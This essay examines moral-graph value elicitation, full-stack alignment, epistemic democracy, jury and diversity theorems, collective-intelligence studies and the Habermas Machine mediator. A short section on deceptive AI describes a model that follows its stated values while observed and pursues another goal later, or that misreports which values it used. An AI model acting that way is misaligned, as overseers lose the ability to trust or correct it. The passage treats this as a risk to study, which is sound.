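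Preferences also leave out the reasons for a disagreement. One group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want to limit it because harmful speech damages people's dignity. The groups could argue about those reasons and perhaps move closer together, but a preference ranking records only that they want different things.

Written principles give a model more information, but it still has to interpret them. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, a rule to "be helpful" might mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas. Slogans are harder to interpret, because someone who writes "Family Values" may be describing what they care about or only showing which side they are on.

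A model might cope with vague principles by drawing on what it already knows about good behaviour. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) concede that this could work, but object that nobody could then tell which values the model was using, or whether those values were better than average.

### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues take their definition of values from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who describes them as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something they care about for its own sake.

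The institute therefore asks people what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. Their answers show the different things people mean by the same word. Of three people who value honesty, one might watch for weak evidence behind their claims, another for ways the listener could misunderstand them, and a third for a feeling that their words don't match what they believe.

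In Moral Graph Elicitation, each participant starts with a difficult question that a user might ask ChatGPT. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a rule or slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It may also ask for a personal story or ask about someone the participant admires. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit the card.

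The software merges cards that would direct people's attention to the same things. When it replaced participants' cards with merged versions, 95% said the new card represented them well.

### Which value is wiser

Participants then compare values that other people have supplied. By the paper's definition, a person considers value B wiser than value A in a given context if, having learned to choose by B, they would no longer need A. This might be because B clarifies what really mattered about A or balances A with something else that matters.

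Few people could apply that definition directly, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from A to B. In one story, a parent who used to focus on discipline comes to see that curiosity is a better way to reach the sense of achievement they had wanted for their child. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser.

If most people say yes and few think the change should go the other way, the software draws an arrow from A to B. The cards and arrows form the moral graph. Each arrow applies only in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress.

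To choose the winning card for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A card scores highly if many arrows point to it, and an arrow from a high-scoring card counts for more.

This example uses two cards from the trial, Inspiring Discipline and Igniting Curiosity. The third card, Setting Limits, and the votes are invented.

| Story | Wiser | Not wiser | Not sure | Arrow? |
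|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting Limits → Inspiring Discipline | 17 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Inspiring Discipline → Igniting Curiosity | 16 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Setting Limits → Igniting Curiosity | 9 | 8 | 3 | No |

Imagine someone who wanders around this graph. In PageRank's customary version, they follow an arrow 85% of the time and jump to a random card the other 15%. From a card with no outgoing arrow, they always jump at random. A card's score is the share of time they spend on it. If L, D and C are the scores for limits, discipline and curiosity, then

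L = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × C/3

D = L + 0.85 × L

C = L + 0.85 × D

The three scores must add up to 1, which gives L ≈ 0.18, D ≈ 0.34 and C ≈ 0.47. Discipline and curiosity each have one arrow pointing to them, but curiosity scores higher because its arrow comes from a card that also has an arrow pointing to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

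The example also shows a weakness. The ranking puts curiosity far ahead of limits, yet people who compared the two directly were almost evenly split. The method assumes that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold over one step but needs more research.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The institute tested the procedure in 2023 on about 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three questions. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. The third is what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

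The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and about three-quarters gained respect for the others.

The paper also reports that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, but they were asked only about the position of their own card. Each participant saw their card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether its position was fair. An appendix describes the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser card over their own. That is a different claim, since a person could easily think their card's position was fair and still prefer it to the wiser one.

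For comparison, the institute ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, one of which repeated the consultation behind Collective Constitutional AI. The moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy, meaning whether people had reason to accept the result. Some of the difference may come from the experience, since a private conversation about what matters to you is more flattering than voting on strangers' statements. In *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) point out that nobody had yet used a model trained on the graph, and they expect satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

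Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards apply to new situations. They mixed cards from a participant's chosen question with cards from the other two and asked which were wise to use. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. They take this as evidence that the cards generalise. But the software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own, and the result might also mean that the cards are vague enough to fit almost anything.

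Ordinary voting gives knowledgeable people no more influence than anyone else, and choosing experts in advance means someone has to decide who they are. The institute hoped the graph would bring good ideas to the top without either problem. In the abortion case, it treated women who had considered an abortion as the experts. Participants mentioned this experience in 60 conversations, and the most common value in those conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them. As the researchers added more people's judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

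This result covers one value on one question, and the paper has no independent evidence that the card gives better advice. Opponents of abortion might also dispute the choice of experts. The result does show that the ranking can pick out a view that direct voting would have missed. The ranking is worth testing on questions where experts can be shown to be right.

### Whether people converge

The institute's largest claim is that much political disagreement about values is an illusion. Edelman and Klingefjord found cases in which a Republican chose one value, a Democrat chose another, and both judged a third wiser than their own. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, disagreement about direction led them to drop only two.

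Participants agreed on how a chatbot should give advice. For example, people who disagreed about abortion could agree that ChatGPT should help a confused person think the choice through. This agreement is useful to a company that serves both parties, but it would not settle whether a legislature should restrict abortion or a government should slow AI development. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are about who wins and who loses, and that no balancing value will resolve them. They suggest voting or separate models in those cases.

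The procedure also removes disagreement. The interview turns opposing slogans into milder cards, and the software leaves out arrows that people dispute, so the resulting graph would show fairly little disagreement even if the public were divided.

GPT-4 has a lot of influence over the outcome because it conducts the interviews, writes the cards, suggests which ones to compare and writes stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may be judging the story more than the values. The institute could test this by writing equally persuasive stories in both directions and checking whether people's judgements reversed. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of model bias and hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations.

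A transcript in the paper's appendix shows how a disagreement can be lost. A Christian participant began by saying that abortion was murder. After several questions, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". But the institute was collecting cards for a single model that it wanted people of every ideology to consider wise. The participant finally approved the card while still insisting that it applied "only with fellow Christians", though the card in the paper has no such limit.

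This participant saw "Thou shalt not kill" as a command that needed no deeper value to justify it. The institute's definition excludes moral rules that are binding in themselves, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Edelman and Klingefjord admit in a footnote that some rules have no underlying value, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person.

The trial also took place in a single country. Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet known how well the method works in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The evidence so far supports only the claim that Americans from both parties can often agree on how a chatbot should advise someone.

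### What the method offers against deceptive AI

An AI system can go wrong because its developers gave it a bad goal, or because it learned a different goal than they intended. Moral graphs address the first problem. A system with the second problem could follow the graph while developers were watching and pursue something else later, and a better graph would not prevent this.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the graph also helps protect a model's values from manipulation. A person or an AI system that wanted to control a powerful model could use money, rhetoric or hacking to corrupt the values its developers train it on. Because participants have to explain how they made real choices, it should be harder to get a slogan or an advertising message into the graph. The trial tested this only on sincere participants, and the paper leaves hackers and other bad actors to later work.

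Edelman and Klingefjord also hope that a model could state which values it was using, so that researchers could check whether it was paying attention to the things on the card. A deceptive model might name a value it had not used, so the check would depend on reliable ways of looking inside the model.

Their most ambitious idea is that a superintelligent system could add new values and arrows to the graph, with humans checking its reasoning. They set three conditions. The system must not be able to invent convincing arguments for whatever change it likes, people must still be able to follow the reasoning, and a long series of sensible-looking steps must not lead to a bizarre conclusion. The trial gives some reason to worry about the first condition. Participants rarely disputed the direction of the changes in GPT-4's stories, which may mean they recognised wisdom or a good story can easily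 persuade them.

### Full-stack alignment

Even a perfect moral graph would guide only the models trained on it. Many developers aim instead for a system that does what its user wants, and the institute thinks this could cause harm even if it worked. If every political campaign had an AI system that faithfully followed its instructions to win votes, competition would push each campaign towards more manipulative messages, and voters would find it harder to judge any of them.

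Edelman and colleagues call their answer "full-stack alignment", which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. The "stack" runs from individuals through companies to markets and governments, and information about what people want is lost on the way up. A user wants meaningful contact with friends, but the recommendation algorithm measures engagement, the company measures daily active users, and the market measures quarterly revenue. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* (Klingefjord, Edelman and Lowe, 2025) describes the same pattern in schools, where a love of learning becomes a test score.

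States could also become less responsive to their citizens. Governments look after people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and fighting, that incentive would weaken, much as some governments with large oil revenues have neglected their citizens.

The proposed remedy is "thick models of value", a family of methods that place conditions on what counts as a value without listing the correct values. Edelman and colleagues compare them to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. A method might admit only criteria that are part of living well, as values cards do. It might require a norm to come from a community's actual practice, or a value to hold up from many points of view. It might require a new value to improve on an older one, for example by correcting an oversight.

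*Full-Stack Alignment* applies this to five kinds of system:

| Area | Example of failure | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | An engaging assistant makes vulnerable users dependent on it | An assistant that asks what a user values about health, say, and plans around the answer |
| AI workers | An AI moderator bans members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur | Agents that learn a community's norms and consider whether its members could justify a rule to one another |
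| Negotiation | AI agents escalate a small trade dispute into sanctions and cyberattacks | Agents that commit themselves to stated values and look for deals that each side can justify |
| Markets | AI companions displace human relationships | Intermediaries that pay companies for the good they do their customers |
| Regulation | A company's AI obtains permits for a project before the people it displaces can respond | AI representatives that negotiate on the public's behalf, using a record of its values |

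The weak point of the argument is that companies often know engagement is a poor measure of friendship but pursue it because it is profitable. A richer description of their users' values would not change that. The market proposal addresses this problem with an AI intermediary that would bargain for thousands of consumers at once and pay, for example, an AI assistant company according to how much its users benefited by their own standards.

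This would give the company a reason to care, but also a reason to manipulate the measure. If payment depended on users' reports of a flourishing life, an assistant might learn to make people say they were flourishing. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the open research questions, along with how to overcome the bargaining power of large AI companies.

### Tests since 2023

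The main paper on full-stack alignment describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and uses the 2023 trial as its principal case study. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues said they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph. A $5,550 grant, which Klingefjord describes in *Wise AI* as paying for the next step, covered synthetic data to train an open-source model. The funding site Manifund marks it as complete. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a large "synthetic" moral graph as work in progress. If an AI system supplies the judgements in such a graph, a model may still learn something useful from it, but the institute could no longer claim that the public had chosen the values.

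The economic proposals are at an early stage. According to its list of posts, the Meaning Alignment Institute announced an experiment on market intermediaries in June 2025 and sought testers for a related social app in August. Edelman also told the podcast host Jim Rutt about a "super negotiator" project meant to improve contract negotiations.

The institute has also taken a side in the debate between AI companies. In *Model Integrity and Character*, a February 2026 post, Klingefjord prefers Anthropic's new constitution to OpenAI's Model Spec. He sees the Model Spec as a long list of rules that demand compliance and the constitution as a description of a character, and he thinks a model with integrity is more trustworthy than one that merely obeys. He discusses what kind of values a model should have but not who should choose them.

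## Epistemic democracy as a link between truth and legitimacy

The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a large public can find wiser values than a few engineers would. Political theorists have long debated the broader idea that ordinary people deciding together tend to get things right. If they do, public deliberation could produce decisions that have both the accuracy AI safety strategists need and the legitimacy supporters of democracy want.

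### Three reasons to let people decide

Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic procedures deserve support at least partly because they tend to reach correct decisions. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) traces it to a 1986 article by the philosopher Joshua Cohen. In Cohen's version, some decisions are correct regardless of how people vote. Voters express beliefs about which decisions are correct, and they adjust those beliefs when they learn what others think. A vote on releasing an AI model would fit Cohen's version if people considered whether the release was right for society, but not if they considered only whether they would enjoy using the model.

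Some democrats reject this approach and rely on fairness alone. They hold that a decision has authority because everyone had an equal say in it. Estlund and Landemore object that a coin toss also gives everyone equal influence over the result, and hardly anyone wants to govern by coin toss. A defender of fairness can answer that a vote expresses people's equal status in a way that a coin doesn't, but then has to explain why that status matters enough to preserve even when the votes lead to serious injustice.

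At the other extreme, someone who valued democracy only for its results would have to give it up if a panel of experts made better decisions. Theorists call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy".

David Estlund takes a position between the two, which he calls epistemic proceduralism. He holds that a decision has authority if it comes from a fair procedure that also does better than chance at finding good answers. He grants that an epistocracy, or rule by the most competent, might do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he rejects it because nobody can identify the most competent people beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by them. He thinks a citizen can have good reason to accept a decision she believes is wrong, much as people accept the verdict of a properly run trial even when they disagree with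 it.

Suppose again that a well-informed assembly recommends faster AI development. A follower of Estlund would ask whether such assemblies usually do better than chance. That standard is reasonable for most politics, because a later government can repeal a bad law. But a procedure that was right 55% of the time would meet it, and few people would trust that procedure with a decision that could kill everyone. Because doing better than chance is only a minimum, a safety strategist could accept Estlund's framework and demand a much higher standard for irreversible decisions.

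### The jury theorem

The best-known reason to expect crowds to be right is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above 50%, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

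With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, already better than any one voter. Larger groups do much better, unless the voters are slightly worse than chance:

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
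|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | under 0.1% |

The theorem amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have, and it gives no help in finding out which column a particular group belongs in.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. They may still have read the same newspapers, learned the same concepts or heard the same misleading witness. A shared influence that misleads one voter probably misleads others too.

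A popular AI model would be an unusually powerful shared influence on voters. The encyclopedia describes an older model of voting with an "opinion leader", whose judgement each voter copies with some probability. Suppose the leader is a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and each of 101 voters copies it with probability c and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. Each voter is then right with probability c + 0.6(1 − c) when the chatbot is right, and 0.6(1 − c) when it is wrong.

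| Chance that a voter copies the chatbot | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% |

The chatbot is more accurate than any of the voters, so each of them would judge better by copying it, but the group gets worse once people copy it more than one time in six. Beyond that point, when the chatbot is wrong, each voter has less than a 50% chance of being right, and a large enough group will almost always be wrong too. A chatbot that was right 99% of the time would improve the group, but its rare mistakes would still go unchallenged. People who used it to find evidence and then weighed that evidence themselves would probably lose less of their independence.

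Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a more realistic version of the theorem. It allows for shared influences and for occasions when the evidence points the wrong way, as long as helpful evidence is at least as common as equally misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better because individual mistakes cancel out, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100% because they cannot make up for bad evidence. If the shared evidence favours the truth on 70% of occasions, favours neither side on 10% and misleads on 20%, even an enormous group will be right only 75% of the time, because it gets half of the neutral cases right.

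### Diversity and ability

Condorcet's voters never talk to each other. To support the case for deliberation, epistemic democrats have relied on a result from the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page simulated simple programs, or "agents", searching for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every agent has three jump lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of its jumps helps. The next agent then starts from that point, and the group finishes when no member can find a higher point.

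Hong and Page ranked the agents by how well they did alone, then compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. When jumps could be up to 20 points long, there were 6,840 possible agents. The best ten averaged 93.5 and the random ten averaged 96.1. The top agents tended to have similar jumps and so got stuck in the same places, whereas when one random agent got stuck, another could often find an improvement.

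Hong and Page then proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that every solution except the best can be improved by some agent, and that one agent is better on average than any other. Under these conditions, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn team beats a team of the best individuals from a larger pool. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability".

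Landemore made this idea central to her case for democracy. *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore, 2012) argues that good collective decisions depend more on how differently the participants think than on how able each of them is. Because nobody can know in advance which problems a country will face, nobody can know which ways of thinking it will need. The easiest way to be ready is to include everyone, or a random sample when there are too many people for a discussion. Her book *Democratic Reason* adds majority rule as a second mechanism and concludes that democracy is "smart" as well as just, in the words of The Living Library's summary.

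In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She found that the theorem as stated fails if two solutions can have the same value, because one agent might replace the first with the second and another might change it back, without the group making progress.

Her more damaging objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. She illustrates this with six agents and a die. Fifty rolls determine the random team, which will almost certainly contain all six agents, who by assumption always find the best solution together. Another 10,000 rolls produce the pool from which the best 50 are picked. These will almost certainly be 50 copies of the top agent, and the theorem assumes that 50 copies do no better than one. The team that contains everybody therefore beats a single agent who sometimes fails. Page had applied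 the result to hiring 200 people from a pool of thousands, but employers cannot hire 50 copies of an applicant, and 50 talented people would not all make the same mistakes.

Thompson also reran the simulation and confirmed the numbers. She then built the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the typical random team. She argues that the random teams did well because randomness often helps a search, as computer scientists have known for decades.

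*Groups of diverse problem solvers* partly answers the point about copies. In it, Hong and Page wrote that the best agents are identical only because of a mathematical simplification, and would be merely similar in a more general version. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem more broadly. It calls Thompson's objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant and argues that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, although it credits her point about randomness. A simplified model can illustrate an idea without describing real people, but an illustration is not enough to support Page's earlier claim that the result is a logical truth like the Pythagorean theorem, or Landemore's that it changed how she thinks about experts.

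*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) takes the criticism further. The theorem's assumptions imply that a large enough random team always agrees unanimously on the right answer, yet Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely produces unanimity. Romaniega also builds a rival model in which agents can disagree and a more able group beats a more diverse one. He doesn't think either model reveals much about politics, but he argues that if Landemore's reasoning worked, it would support including everyone above some threshold of ability, which is a form of epistocracy.

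A related formula has the same problem. For numerical forecasts, a group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose the true figure is 36 and two people guess 20 and 40. Their average guess is 30, so the group's squared error is 36, which is the average individual squared error of 136 minus the variance of 100. If they guess 10 and 50 instead, the variance rises to 400, but the average individual squared error rises to 436, so the group does no better. Landemore treats a unit of diversity as worth as much as a unit of ability, and Romaniega replies that changing one usually changes the other.

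Later work on the simulation supports a cautious reading. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* shows that the result depends on how random the landscape is. On a completely random ring, one point reveals nothing about its neighbours, so there is little for an expert to know. In one of Hong and Page's runs, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, a very small difference in ability. Berger, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversität und Demokratie*, argue that the top agents should not count as experts. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't show when.

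The remaining idea, that people who think alike get stuck in the same places, is plausible. Experiments are a better way than this theorem to find out whether it holds for human groups.

### The argument for safety strategists

Supporters of citizens' assemblies often claim that the assemblies improve decisions and make people more willing to accept them. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* AI, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) propose a global assembly to set boundaries for the technology and local ones to write policy. *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, which Landemore wrote with the democracy campaigner Rich Wilson for Democracy Without Borders, adds that AI companies have a conflict of interest between profit and human welfare. Addressed to people who work on catastrophic risk, the argument has four steps.

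1. Good decisions about advanced AI must be correct, and the people they affect must accept them.
2. Inclusive deliberation makes correct decisions more likely.
3. Inclusive deliberation makes people more likely to accept the decisions.
4. Safety strategists should therefore support it.

Extinction risk is a demanding test of each step. The first step holds for some decisions and not others. If engineers find a flaw in how a model learns its goals, they need to fix it correctly, and public acceptance hardly matters. A limit on training powerful models, however, would burden companies, workers and patients waiting for new medicines. It might also have to last through several changes of government, and even a correct limit would do little good if voters repealed it after two years.

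The second step is difficult because nobody has a record of judging extinction risks correctly. Voters can see whether last year's road repairs worked, but they can't check a past estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Nobody can therefore say whether citizens belong in the 60% column or the 45% column. Hong and Page's agents can also see at once whether a new point is higher than the old one, and they move only if it is. People lack this advantage here, because a society that releases a dangerous system may learn how good that choice was only when it can no longer go back.

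The available evidence on technical problems is also discouraging for the assembly. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making*, a simulation study, cites earlier research in which ability tended to matter more than diversity for difficult technical or mathematical problems. But AI experts have no record of judging extinction risks either, so Estlund's doubt about identifying the most competent people applies especially strongly here. Many of the people who know most about frontier systems also work for companies that profit from them.

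The best argument for an assembly is therefore that it would make different mistakes from the companies. Even with less expertise, it could catch errors that the companies all have a reason to make. This depends on where its members get their information. An assembly that heard only from company scientists, and asked the companies' chatbots to explain the rest, would probably make many of the same errors.

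For the third step, Landemore and her co-authors point to Ireland, where assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to successful referendums. Both are good examples of acceptance, but the whole electorate had the final vote. They don't show that people would accept a burdensome rule from a hundred strangers, still less from a global assembly in which their country might have one or two members. Acceptance is also different from legitimacy, since the public might reject a fair decision it had good reason to accept, or accept a decision from a celebrity who had no right to make it.

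The second and third steps also interact. If an assembly underestimated the danger from AI, its public standing would make the mistake harder to correct, because anyone who kept warning about the risk would seem to be defying the people. In most areas of policy, visible failures eventually weaken support for a bad decision, but with extinction the failure might come too late to correct the decision. So public acceptance helps a safety strategist only if the decision is reasonably sound, which the theorems cannot guarantee. The argument gives strategists much more reason to support assemblies on broad, lasting rules that need public consent than to ask an assembly whether a particular model is dangerous.

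### Values for citizens, facts for experts

One way to act on that difference is to divide the work. Citizens would decide what society values and how much risk it should accept. Experts would diagnose technical failures, because this calls for speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes confidential information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand, and afterwards an assembly would review whether they had stayed within them.

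The choice of a voting rule shows why citizens have a proper role in AI safety decisions. Suppose 101 reviewers vote independently on whether to release a model, and each is right 60% of the time for both safe and dangerous models. Under majority rule, they would release a dangerous model about 2% of the time and block a safe one equally often. If release required 68 votes, they would almost never release a dangerous model, but they would block about 92% of the safe ones. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much worse a catastrophe is than a delay, which technical knowledge alone can't settle.

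The line between factual questions and value judgments becomes less clear when citizens try to say how much risk is acceptable. People may refuse a 1% chance of disaster in exchange for better software but accept it to avoid a 5% chance from a rival's less careful project. Their answer depends on what the technology will achieve and what others will do if they refuse, which are factual questions on which experts disagree. It also depends on whether the assembly counts the lives of people not yet born, who make up most of those extinction would affect.

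Experts cannot avoid value judgements. A tester has to decide how much suspicious behaviour justifies an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Setting the threshold is the same choice as choosing between 51 votes and 68, although it can look purely technical in a laboratory.

Suppose an assembly sets the limit for a release at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and three experts estimate the risk at 0.01%, 0.05% and 10%. The median estimate is 0.05%, which would allow the release. The average is about 3.4%, more than thirty times the limit, which would block it. The outcome therefore depends on who chooses between the median and the average, and on who decided to invite the third expert.

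A strict division, in which citizens deal only with values and experts only with facts, would also undo the argument for safety strategists. The experts would be responsible for getting the facts right, and the citizens would supply consent. Inclusive deliberation would then improve accuracy only if questions of value also have better and worse answers. Estlund and Landemore assume that they do, at least in the sense that some political decisions are morally wrong, but a strategist who sees values as mere preferences could not rely on the second step of the argument.

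The division works better if citizens also decide how to handle expert disagreement. An assembly could require that some of the experts have no ties to AI companies, that dissenting risk estimates be published, and that companies postpone a release whenever credible estimates differ by more than, say, a factor of ten. Citizens can judge such rules without being able to estimate the risk, much as jurors can decide what to do when two medical witnesses contradict each other. The assembly could revise the rules after a near miss, but the rules for the worst case would have to be good enough the first time.

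## What research on collective intelligence shows

The theorems behind epistemic democracy depend on assumptions about how people reason, and experiments with real groups can test some of them. The review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* distinguishes the "wisdom of crowds", which comes from combining many independent judgements, from what people achieve by working together. Citizens' assemblies depend on people working together, so the most relevant experiments give a group a shared task.

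### The c factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute this to general intelligence, or g. They measure it with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called c, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*.

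"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (Woolley et al., 2010) reports two studies of 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between task scores. One factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, and the next for 18%. In the second study, of 152 groups, the figures were 44% and 20%.

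The 43% sounds larger than it is. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first factor's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, the factor would explain 42% of the total variance, close to the reported figure. But five unrelated tasks would still give 20%, because each would account for a fifth of the total variance. When Woolley and colleagues counted only the variance that the tasks share, the factor explained 31% in the first study and 35% in the second.

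At the end of the first study, each group played checkers against a computer. A group's c score predicted how well it played (a correlation of 0.52), but the average intelligence of its members did not do so significantly (0.18). Groups had higher c scores when their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because women did better on the eye test.

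Much of digital democrats' software is meant to produce equal turn-taking. However, Woolley and colleagues observed who spoke and did not assign some groups to speak equally, so good groups may simply share the conversation more. Research cited in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also suggests that many people score near the top of the eye test, so it may barely distinguish between them.

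### The dispute over a general factor

The largest study supporting c, the general factor of collective intelligence, is by the original researchers and their collaborators. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor, which explained 44% of the variance on average. How well a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, and was about twice as important as its members' individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021).

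Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a factor that explains much of the variation in group performance across many kinds of task. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found 19 samples, seven of them from researchers unconnected with Woolley. Every attempt by researchers connected with Woolley reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely.

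The choice of tasks may explain some of this. Two independent studies that used only three dissimilar tasks, such as brainstorming and choosing college applicants, found weak correlations between the tasks. Three others used questions from established intelligence tests and found strong correlations. But the researchers in those three thought they were measuring members' individual intelligence, which accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups in their data.

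Rowe and colleagues also combined the studies that had tested c on a separate task, nearly all of them by Woolley and her co-authors. The average correlation was 0.26, so c accounted for about 7% of the differences in performance. In the smaller set of studies that reported members' intelligence, members' intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance. Earlier reviews of a much larger literature found a correlation of 0.28, about the same as for c.

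More recent work has moved away from a single factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found that two factors fitted better than one, though they studied only 85 students in 29 groups. They also point out that Riedl and colleagues pooled only their own studies, about half of them published. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 22 studies and now favour a hierarchical model in which collective intelligence emerges from memory, attention and reasoning.

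The disagreement matters for AI policy because deciding how to govern AI involves planning, creativity and conflicting motives. A review described by Rowe, Hattie and Munro found several factors for tasks of this kind, but a single factor for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. A group's score on puzzles would therefore be a poor guide to whether it would make a good citizens' assembly. Moreover, c ranks groups against one another, so it doesn't measure whether a group would judge better than its best member or a panel of experts.

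### How the Habermas Machine works

Even a group that reasons well may struggle to agree on what to say. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator to help with this, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named the mediator the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

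The system mediates among the members of a group, usually five, who each communicate with it privately and never speak to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the 16.
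4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and each writes a criticism of the top one.
6. The system writes new statements that take account of the criticisms. The members rank these too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose three members want lower taxes and two want higher taxes, and the model has written three nearly identical low-tax statements and one high-tax statement. If everyone voted for a single favourite, the three low-tax members might each pick a different version, and the high-tax statement would win with two votes. In pairs, each low-tax statement beats the high-tax one by 3 to 2. If the results form a cycle, so that A beats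 B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of each chain of victories.

This stops similar statements from splitting the vote, but it is still a form of majority rule. Polis's group-informed consensus would give a lower score to a statement that two of the five rejected. The Habermas Machine has to protect minorities when it writes statements, by making them acceptable to more people and revising them after criticism.

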